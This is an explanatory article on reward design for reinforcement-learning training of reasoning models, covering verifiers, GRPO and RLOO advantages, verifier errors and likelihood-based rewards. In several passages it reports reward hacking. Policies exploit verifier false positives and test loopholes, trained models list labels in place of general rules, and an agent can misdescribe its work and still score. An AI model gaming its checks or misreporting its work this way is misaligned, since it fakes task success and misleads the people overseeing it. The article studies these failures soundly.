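# Reward design for training language models to reason without a hand-written pass/fail check for each benchmark

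## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason, and what the reward does

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Developers usually make one by taking a model that has already learned to predict text and training it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a rule assigns each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is usually binary, with a program written for that benchmark or type of task giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) names two possible drawbacks. Somebody has to design the reward for each benchmark, and binary rewards can be sparse, so a model struggling with a problem may receive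 no reward. Researchers who work on reward design look for other ways to compute the reward and test how well the resulting models reason.

### Text as a sequence of probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products shrink fast, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

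$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens. The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, and is treated as a probability distribution over the texts it can write. Its adjustable parameters are $\theta$. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. A response of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.00003, but its log-probability is −10.5, which is easier to work with.

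Perplexity expresses the same quantity per token. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, which comes to 1.41 for the three-token answer. A perplexity of 1 means certainty, and a perplexity of 10 means the same average uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers often measure perplexity on the reference answer, which the dataset stores as correct and where a lower value is better.

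Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the log-probability of each token in the given answers. It could also teach reasoning if there were enough good worked solutions, but most datasets contain only questions and answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say reinforcement learning predominates because written-out reasoning is scarce. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own chain of thought, the reasoning text before the final answer, and receives a score for the result.

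Greedy decoding generates text by picking the model's most likely token at every step, while sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. Training relies on sampling because it needs attempts that differ from one another. Evaluations use both methods, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it.

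Sampling also gives rise to a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues introduced it for computer code in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Their estimator draws $n$ samples, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct answers among 16, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.73. The simpler formula $1-(1-0.25)^4$ gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues showed that it consistently underestimates pass@k. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator is valid only if the samples are independent draws for the same prompt. A model can improve at pass@1 without improving at pass@k for large $k$. This happens when training makes the model give correct answers more often on problems it already solved occasionally.

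### One training step

Each training step begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to it, each a chain of thought $z$ followed by an answer $a$. A reward $R$ scores every response, and the algorithm then changes the policy's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a run of 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step, 16 responses to each question, and up to 32,768 tokens per response (later 65,536).

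The goal is to maximise the expected reward over the prompts $p$ in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p),\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p, z)} \left[ R(z,a) \right]$$

To improve $J$, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which $J$ rises fastest. For a single prompt, and with $y$ standing for the chain of thought and answer together, $J$ is the sum over all possible responses of $\pi_\theta(y \mid p)\,R(y)$. Only the first factor depends on the parameters. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is itself an average over the policy's own samples:

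$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid p) \right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid p)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move along it. This is the policy gradient. Nobody has to differentiate the reward, so anything that returns a number can serve as one, whether a text comparison, a run of unit tests or another model's verdict. (If the reward itself depends on $\theta$, as likelihood rewards do, the gradient gains a second term.)

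This estimate is noisy when it uses the raw reward. The standard way to reduce its variance is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the policy would be expected to earn on that prompt. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better a response did than expected. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples.

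Two ways of computing the advantage recur throughout the literature. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) takes as baseline for each response the mean reward of the *other* responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The idea goes back to Kool and colleagues in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (2024) presents it as a method for language models. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) appeared in the same year in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

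$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Both methods omit the value model used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm. The value model is a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward and uses a lot of memory.

Suppose the policy answers a problem four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Under RLOO, each response's baseline is the mean reward of the other three. The correct response has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, and each wrong response has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. Under GRPO, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the advantage is 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 for the correct response and −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong one.

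| Rewards of the four responses | RLOO: correct / wrong | GRPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 / −0.33 | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 / −0.67 | 1 / −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.33 / −1 | 0.58 / −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most for reward design. When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the parameters do not change, whether the policy solves the problem reliably or hardly ever. (GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$.) If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all the rewards in a group of $G$ responses are equal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that it solves one time in twenty, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct response. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied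 the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would have equal rewards and so contribute nothing to training. The training recipe in *DAPO* (2025) samples extra prompts and discards those whose responses all get the same reward, which keeps each batch full but still spends compute generating the discarded responses. A reward with finer gradations than 0 and 1 would rarely tie, which is part of the appeal of some of the alternatives.

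The only real difference between the RLOO and GRPO advantages is that GRPO divides by $\sigma$. RLOO's leave-one-out advantage is the reward minus the group mean, times a constant $G/(G-1)$ that the learning rate can absorb. For binary rewards with $k$ correct responses, $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update on a prompt is proportional to $\sigma$ with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it, so GRPO gives relatively more weight to prompts on which the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. On Big-Math, the division raises these prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. Some researchers regard this as a bias and drop the division. Lambert points out that doing so reduces the weight of a hard problem with a single success among many failures, which may be just the kind of problem worth learning from.

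Both methods reward the response as a whole, not its individual steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally describes each token as an action, with a reward for the outcome given only at the last token. The training loss in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) multiplies the log-probability of the entire sequence, including the chain of thought, by a single advantage. Every token in a muddled derivation that happens to end in the right number therefore gets the same reinforcement as every token in a clean one. Training favors good reasoning only to the extent that it leads to rewarded answers more often.

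### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Many training runs add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model, called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses written by the current policy, $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere and grows as the current policy writes more text to which the reference policy assigns low probability. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

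In *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) varied $\beta$ and found that with a weaker penalty the policy drifted further and its average score over the whole set of evaluations typically fell. DeepSeek used a very light penalty for its reasoning model ($\beta = 0.001$) and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Lambert notes that many later reasoning projects have switched the penalty off. PPO and GRPO have a separate safeguard called clipping. Once an update has changed the probability of a sampled token by more than a set ratio in the desired direction, that token stops contributing to the gradient.

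### When the reward is wrong

A verifier is the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct by checking it against a reference answer or a test. It can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong answer that earns the reward, such as a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests. A false negative is a correct answer that earns no reward, as when a program that compares strings rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) define the false positive rate as the probability of a reward given a wrong answer, and the false negative rate as the probability of no reward given a correct one.

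In the four-sample example, if the verifier gives the only reward of 1 to a wrong answer, that answer gets the full advantage, and the update makes it more likely and the other three less likely. If the verifier rejects the only correct answer, all four rewards are 0 and the step is wasted. If other answers in the group are rewarded, a rejected correct answer gets a negative advantage, and the policy learns to avoid it.

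False positives from the verifier can compound over thousands of training steps. A phrase or format that triggers them earns above-average rewards, so the policy produces it more often and earns still more. In reward hacking, the measured reward rises this way while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. This requires no intent from the model, since the update reinforces whatever the verifier accepts.

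### Where the binary reward came from

Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots relied on a reward model, a network that developers trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. Lambert and colleagues kept that method's objective, including its KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that checked whether a response was correct. A correct response earned 10 points and any other earned none. They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name still in use. They trained on about 30,000 prompts, half from two mathematics collections (GSM8K and MATH) and half instructions with checkable constraints. Each source needed its own way of extracting and checking an answer. They acknowledged that others had already trained models on matching answers in mathematics and on the results of running code. Their contribution was to make this kind of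 training one stage in the training of a general-purpose model.

*DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared two months after *Tülu 3* (November 2024), showed how well the method could work without any worked examples. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and started from a model that had only learned to predict text. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, the share of problems the model solved with a single sampled answer rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, without any direct reward for length. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these reasoning tasks because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large runs and that retraining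 them takes extra computation.

That success made the hand-written check the standard, but every kind of task needs its own check, and researchers are divided among four ways of dealing with this. The first keeps exact checks and tries to make the checking programs cover more kinds of tasks with fewer errors. The second, likelihood rewards, needs only a reference answer, and scores a chain of thought by the probability that the policy assigns to that answer after writing the chain. The third uses a grading model, or judge, to score a response against a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The fourth, label-free rewards, needs only the policy, and rewards a response for agreeing with the majority of the policy's other answers or for the policy's confidence in writing it.

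## Hand-written verifiers: the case for them and what they cost

Developers have good reasons to keep exact checks. A program that compares two answers needs no graphics processor and usually finishes in well under a second. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, ran 307,420 such comparisons on five ordinary machines. The answers such a program accepts are also nearly always right. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accepted were correct.

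A hand-written verifier also stays the same throughout training, whereas a learned grader can lose accuracy as the policy's wrong answers become more plausible. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without access to reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Comparing with a stored answer avoids this problem, because if the reference is 12, an answer of 13 is marked wrong however fluent the derivation.

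With a hand-written verifier, someone has to write rules for every form an answer can take. These rules mark many correct answers wrong, and most of the work people want done has no reference answer to compare with.

### How a mathematics verifier works

Suppose the reference answer is "1/2" and the model ends its derivation with 0.5. The verifier first has to extract the model's answer. Developers usually instruct the model to put its final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command, and the verifier reads the contents of the box. If the model writes "The answer is 0.5" instead, some verifiers will fail to extract the number.

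The program then normalises both answers by stripping dollar signs and spaces, perhaps removing units, and converting the different LaTeX commands for a fraction into one. The reference is now a fraction in standard form, but the policy's answer is still "0.5".

The verifier then compares the two answers. A program that compares only characters treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different and gives a reward of 0. If the strings differ, one of the four verifiers that Xin tested also evaluates both answers as numbers and accepts them if they are close enough, so it matches 1/2 with 0.5. If that fails too, it uses SymPy, a Python algebra library, to test whether the two expressions are equivalent. This last stage can match $(a+5)(b+2)$ with its expanded form.

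"Close enough" needs a definition, and Xin's example shows how easily one goes wrong. The verifier accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $r$ if

$$|a - r| \le 10^{-4} \times |r|$$

For a reference of 10,000 the permitted error is 1, so the verifier accepts 10,001. When Xin tested it on answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them for references below 10,000 and accepted all of them for references of 10,000 or more. The accepted answers are wrong if the problem asks for a count. A tolerance ten times tighter would only move the threshold to 100,000, and would also reject 0.6667 for 2/3, which the current tolerance accepts. The other three verifiers made no such error at any size.

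### Correct answers that the rules refuse

Xin mainly studied the opposite error, false negatives. Xin took 4,990 stored answers, rewrote them in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, and ran each verifier on the original and rewritten versions. Any rejection is then a false negative, and nobody has to judge the case. Xin used 43 kinds of rewriting and scored each verifier only on the kinds it is claimed to handle.

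| Verifier | Returned a verdict | Accepted equivalent rewrites | Accepted, leaving out synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of code | 100% | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| String, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 100% | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 100% | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The last two rows show the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, under two settings. The settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. Papers rarely report such settings, so two teams can use the same library on the same dataset and train on noticeably different rewards. The second row doesn't show that its verifier's losses came from inputs that made it crash or time out. Whenever it reached a verdict on a rewrite, the verdict was correct.

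The string normaliser rejected 25.4% of equivalent rewrites that paired a fraction with its decimal, as in the worked example. But most failures had simpler causes, and with Math-Verify's default setting, 93.0% came from spaces and punctuation. For example, the library accepts one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. A few lines of code would fix much of this. It's also hard to say how much the fault matters in practice, because Xin did no training runs, and models end their boxed answers with a full stop far less often than the test did.

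*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from real model output instead. The team had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of over 250,000 problems, four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer. The team gave these rejected responses to two larger language models and counted an answer as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5%, were mistakes. The team checked 200 of those by hand and disagreed with the models' judgment on one.

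The 38.5% is the share of *rejected* answers that were correct, not the false negative rate, which is the share of *correct* answers that the checker rejected. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses, and if Prime Verifier accepted nearly all the rest, the false negative rate would be around 10%. This fits a separate measurement in Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones.

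Xu and colleagues sorted the mistaken rejections into seven classes and 31 subclasses. The largest class came from ordinary language, as when the reference is "Any odd number of participants" and the model answers "odd". Others came from notation, such as $(-\infty,-5)$ against $k<-5$, or $1\pm\sqrt{19}$ against the two roots written out. Some examples are more debatable, such as 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, which a teacher who had asked for an exact value would mark wrong. So the 38.5% depends partly on how lenient one thinks a grader should be.

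The two audits suggest different repairs. If the losses come from full stops and line breaks, the rules are fine and only the code needs fixing. If they come from phrasing, no list of rules will ever be complete. Xu and colleagues' evidence seems more relevant to training because it comes from answers a model actually gave, and on data with many worded answers it suggests that phrasing is the problem. The problem is worse outside mathematics. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, rule checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of the correct answers to general-science questions. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that rule-based rewards can do worse as developers add more free-form training data from several subjects.

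A common workaround is to train only on questions whose answers are easy to check, but this can limit how well the model does on other questions. Xu and colleagues built HardVerify-Math, a test of 250 problems with hard-to-verify answers, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of 5,000 questions, using Prime Verifier for both. The model trained on easily checked answers scored 53.0% on the test, while the one trained on hard-to-verify answers scored 58.6%, even though the verifier repeatedly rejected correct answers.

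### Unit tests and faulty references

For code, the verifier extracts the program from the response, runs it on stored inputs in a sandbox (an isolated process with a time limit), and compares the results with stored outputs. The usual reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Running the program largely avoids the problem of equivalent forms, since two programs that behave the same way pass the same tests even if they have no lines in common.

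The tests cover only a few inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests check that [1, 2, 3] gives 3 and [5] gives 5. A program that returns the *last* number passes both. A test with [3, 1, 2] would expose the error, but someone has to think of adding it.

Published test sets have many such gaps. HumanEval is the set of programming problems that Chen and colleagues released along with pass@k. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, measured pass@k fell by up to 28.9%. They also cite work on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a program that searched for loopholes and revised its attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. This figure measures how often a loophole was available, not how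 often training would exploit one, because a policy in training doesn't search so deliberately.

Longer test sets can also be wrong. On MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of these disputed programs were wrong. Language models can write extra tests cheaply, though in the SWE-bench study 61.9% of the repair tests they wrote were defective and rejected the known correct patch. The same researchers did better with a loop that executed each repair before keeping it, which fixed 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60. Fixing a known gap therefore costs little, and finding the gaps is probably the larger expense.

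Reference answers are sometimes wrong, and an exact comparison then rewards the wrong answer and rejects the right one. Gupta and Joshi list errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions, and in 62% of a sample from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Improving the comparison step doesn't fix these errors. Someone has to recheck the answers, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this becomes less feasible as models reach or pass expert level in specialised subjects.

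Even a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of an argument, certifies only that the proof establishes the statement as written in code. If that statement mistranslates the intended problem, the policy earns its reward for proving something else. An audit of five Lean benchmarks, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, produced 4,833 findings, including statements that are trivially true and statements that nobody can prove.

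### When every sample scores zero

On hard prompts, many groups contain no rewarded response and so leave the policy unchanged. Sampling more responses to find one to reward is slow and takes a lot of compute. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 53% of groups of 64 still contain no success.

Part of this scarcity comes from the verifier. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 difficult questions, with eight responses to each, and had larger language models regrade all the responses. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response for 50% of the prompts. Regrading reduced this to 35%. So for about three in ten of the prompts with no accepted response, the policy had produced a correct answer but received no reward for it. Prime Verifier kept making these mistakes, and by the end of training it had rejected at least one correct response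 on roughly half of the questions.

Such rejections tend to cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of groups of eight responses in which rule failures had a within-group correlation of 0.53, although some of that may only reflect the prompt's difficulty. Awkwardly phrased reference answers could explain the clustering, since the checker is then likely to reject all eight versions of the correct answer, and the prompt drops out of training.

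A perfect verifier would not help with the other 35%, because there was no correct answer for it to find. This is the more serious objection to binary rewards. The usual response is to leave out such problems and train on those the policy sometimes solves, so the hardest problems contribute least, even though the policy might learn the most from them.

### Asking a small model only after a rejection

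Defenders of hand-written verifiers respond to these criticisms by keeping the exact check and extending its reach. The most modest version comes from Xu and colleagues themselves. Their rule-based checker still runs first, and its acceptances stand. If it rejects an answer, a small language model called TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer as input and outputs "True" or "False". The team trained TinyV, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 examples labeled by larger models, half of them correct answers and half wrong ones.

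Running it made each training step about 6% longer. A variant that wrote out an analysis before its verdict performed about as well but increased training time from 18.7 hours to 53.7, so the team dropped it. The scores below are percentages of problems solved after training.

| Policy | Reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | rules only | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
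| Qwen2.5-7B | rules, then TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | rules only | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | rules, then TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

The averages rise by 2.6 and 2.8 points, but for the first model nearly all of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math. The team chose those problems because Prime Verifier had marked correct answers to them as wrong, and the training questions also had known false negatives. On the three ordinary benchmarks, the first model gained about 0.2 points on average and the second about 1.6, though much of the second model's gain came from the small AMC set. TinyV clearly helps where the rules often fail, but the evidence that it makes a model better at mathematics in general is weak.

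It also repairs only one kind of error. TinyV never sees an answer that the rules have accepted, so a false positive like 10,001 for 10,000 would remain, and every mistaken "True" adds another. Gupta and Joshi point out that its own false positive rate is unreported. And it still needs a reference answer to compare with. (Larger trained verifiers, which replace the rules altogether, are a different approach and come later.)

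### Generating problems and rewriting questions

Developers can also avoid hard-to-check answers by generating only problems whose answers are easy to check. A puzzle generator is a program that draws random numbers, builds a problem from them and computes the answer. Reasoning Gym is a library of such generators, and the RLVE project adjusts the difficulty of generated problems as the policy improves. Once someone has written the generator and its checker, further problems take almost no work and need no labeling. A developer can also lower the difficulty until the policy succeeds often enough to learn. The answers are reliable enough that researchers use Reasoning Gym's arithmetic tasks for controlled experiments in which they deliberately add verifier errors.

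Generators can produce only some kinds of questions, such as sums and logic grids, but not questions about contract law. A checker may also test a simpler property than the one the puzzle is about. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where the task is to find a general rule, but the checker tests only whether the rule gives the right labels for the listed examples. Models trained by reinforcement learning often just listed the labels instead of giving a general rule, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

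Questions on subjects that generators can't cover can come from the web. Nemotron-CrossThink, which He and colleagues describe, collects questions and answers on law, physics and social science from web pages and converts them to multiple choice. The verifier then only has to compare a letter, which removes almost every formatting problem.

Multiple choice rewards guessing. With four options, a policy that guesses at random earns a reward a quarter of the time, and 90% of its groups of eight responses contain at least one rewarded response. These groups do change the policy, but the updates are largely noise because they reinforce whatever reasoning happened to precede a correct guess. Options also change the task, since a model can rule out three bad answers without being able to produce the good one. Converting a question whose proper answer is an argument into multiple choice also removes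 most of its content.

### Building a world whose state can be checked

Agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, often produce no final answer to compare, and what they write at the end may be untrue. In an example from Microsoft, an agent confirms a hotel guest's request in the conversation but leaves the booking's field for special requests empty. A grader that read only the reply might well pass it.

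ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, checks the database instead. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe the procedure. Every attempt starts from the same database in an isolated session. The agent talks to a simulated customer, played by another language model, and calls tools that read or change records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database field by field with the one correct final state for that task. It looks for wrong values, missing changes and extra ones, such as a duplicate ticket or an edit to another customer's order. With $m$ checks, each giving $c_i = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward is their product:

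$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

One failed check makes the whole reward 0. The order of the agent's actions doesn't affect the reward, so it can look up records in any sequence or recover from a failed call.

Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO and this reward. Its average success rate on the benchmark's 507 tasks, none of which they had used in training, rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. This is slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%, but the standard errors are around two points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 led with 66.5%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 5.7% to 13.3% with a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added parameters. An exact check therefore improved both models on work unrelated to mathematics or code.

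The verifiers took considerable resources to build and use. Microsoft Research observes that the work people want to automate mostly happens in closed systems behind a login, so a developer who wants to train on it has to build a replica. The five fictional companies in ThinkingBox's benchmark together have 103 database tables, 163 tools and over 12,000 words of company policy. The team wrote checks for each task, inspected every case by hand, and discarded tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes that nobody could verify. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, running the benchmark requires a session manager, tool servers, a search engine and access to three language models (the agent, the simulated customer and a judge). Training the 27-billion-parameter model took 24 H100 graphics processors.

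Sparse rewards were a problem here too. Li and colleagues first tested the untrained model on each candidate task and dropped those it probably solved less than 8% of the time and those it almost always solved. Even at an 8% success rate, about half of all groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The individual checks could have provided partial credit, but the training runs multiplied their results into a single all-or-nothing reward. In the end, 187 tasks remained for the largest run.

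The check is exact, but the simulated customer's messages sometimes contain errors. Automatic graders flagged 6.3% of its follow-up messages for contradictions or claims the task didn't support, and human reviewers confirmed about half of the flags in a sample. So perhaps 3% of follow-up messages could mislead an agent that was otherwise working correctly.

Careful construction can keep such checks accurate in technical fields too. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) covers scientific tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. In a blind review of 100 valid and 100 invalid results, the verifier accepted two invalid results and rejected two valid ones. With samples of this size, each true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 7%. The remaining errors involved numerical tolerance and equivalent geometric shapes, a difficulty similar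 to recognizing that "1/2" and "0.5" are equal.

It is less certain that skills learned in a replica carry over to real offices. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) suggests that agents trained in simplified environments may pick up tricks that work only there, and proposes more realistic environments, which would presumably cost more to build. By design, ThinkingBox's reward on 477 of its 507 tasks does not depend on what the agent tells the customer, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly and still score 1. On the other 30 tasks, a language model also judges the reply. Because each task has a single correct final state, the benchmark excludes any case that a competent employee could reasonably settle in more than one way.

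## Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Many errors in hand-written verifiers come from comparing the policy's answer with the reference answer. Likelihood rewards avoid this comparison by giving a chain of thought a higher reward the more probable it makes the reference answer. They require no matching rules or second model to grade answers, and the same few lines of code work for algebra, chemistry and contract law.

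The reward is also continuous, so different chains of thought for the same problem rarely receive the same reward. Even when every sampled answer is wrong, the reference answer may have a probability of 0.02 after one chain of thought and 0.001 after another, and the policy can learn from that difference.

### Scoring a chain of thought in one pass

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a method of this kind, called VeriFree, in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. Suppose the question is how many apples are left, and the reference answer is 6. The policy writes a chain of thought and stops just before its answer. The training program then appends "6" and runs the combined text through the policy. Generating text takes one pass per token because each token depends on the ones before it, but here the text already exists, so a single pass gives the probability of every token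 in the reference answer. The reward is the product of these probabilities. If the policy gives "6" a probability of 0.3 after this chain, the reward is 0.3. The policy doesn't need to write its own answer, because the reward doesn't depend on it.

The extra pass is cheap. *NOVER* (2025), which describes a similar method, puts the scoring at about 5% of total training time.

The reference answer should be joined to the chain at a token boundary, because models process text as tokens, not characters. Zhou and colleagues have the policy put its answer inside a tag, and the tag's closing angle bracket can merge with the characters after it into a single token. Replacing the text after the bracket with the reference answer can therefore change the tokens at the join, and the update then applies to tokens the policy never sampled. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by cutting just before the bracket,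 where no token in standard vocabularies spans the cut. When they cut after the bracket instead, training became unstable.

### Why the probability can replace an exact-match check

As before, $p$ is the prompt, $z$ the chain of thought and $a$ the policy's answer. Write $a^*$ for the reference answer, and suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 only if $a$ is exactly the same string as $a^*$. For a fixed chain, the expected reward is

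$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\big] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid p,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\} = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p,z)$$

Every term in the sum is zero except the one for the reference answer, so the likelihood reward equals the expected binary reward over answers the policy samples after the same chain. Averaging over chains then shows that the two rewards give the same training objective.

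Using the average directly removes one source of noise. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.3, a binary reward is 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.21, while the likelihood reward is always 0.3. Zhou and colleagues extend this to the gradient with the law of total variance. Let $\hat{G}$ be the gradient estimate from one sample:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{G}_{\text{binary}}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a \mid z}(\hat{G}_{\text{binary}})\big] + \mathrm{Var}_z(\hat{G}_{\text{likelihood}})$$

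The first term on the right is the variance added by sampling an answer. It can't be negative, so the likelihood estimate never has higher variance than the estimate based on sampled answers. This is an example of Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its conditional average.

Suppose four chains give the reference answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. With sampled answers and a binary reward, all four would fail about a third of the time, and the advantages would all be zero. Sometimes a weak chain would succeed by luck while the best one failed, and the update would favour the weak one. With the probabilities as rewards, the RLOO advantages are always 0.53, −0.13, −0.20 and −0.20.

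The theorem does not guarantee a minimum reduction in noise. A chain that ends with "so 6 apples are left" nearly determines the answer, so the probability of the reference answer is close to 0 or 1. Sampling the answer then adds little noise that could be removed. The benefit should be largest when the policy's answer is still uncertain after its reasoning.

The gradient has two parts, because the reward itself depends on the policy's parameters:

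$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid p,z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid p) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p,z)\big)\Big]$$

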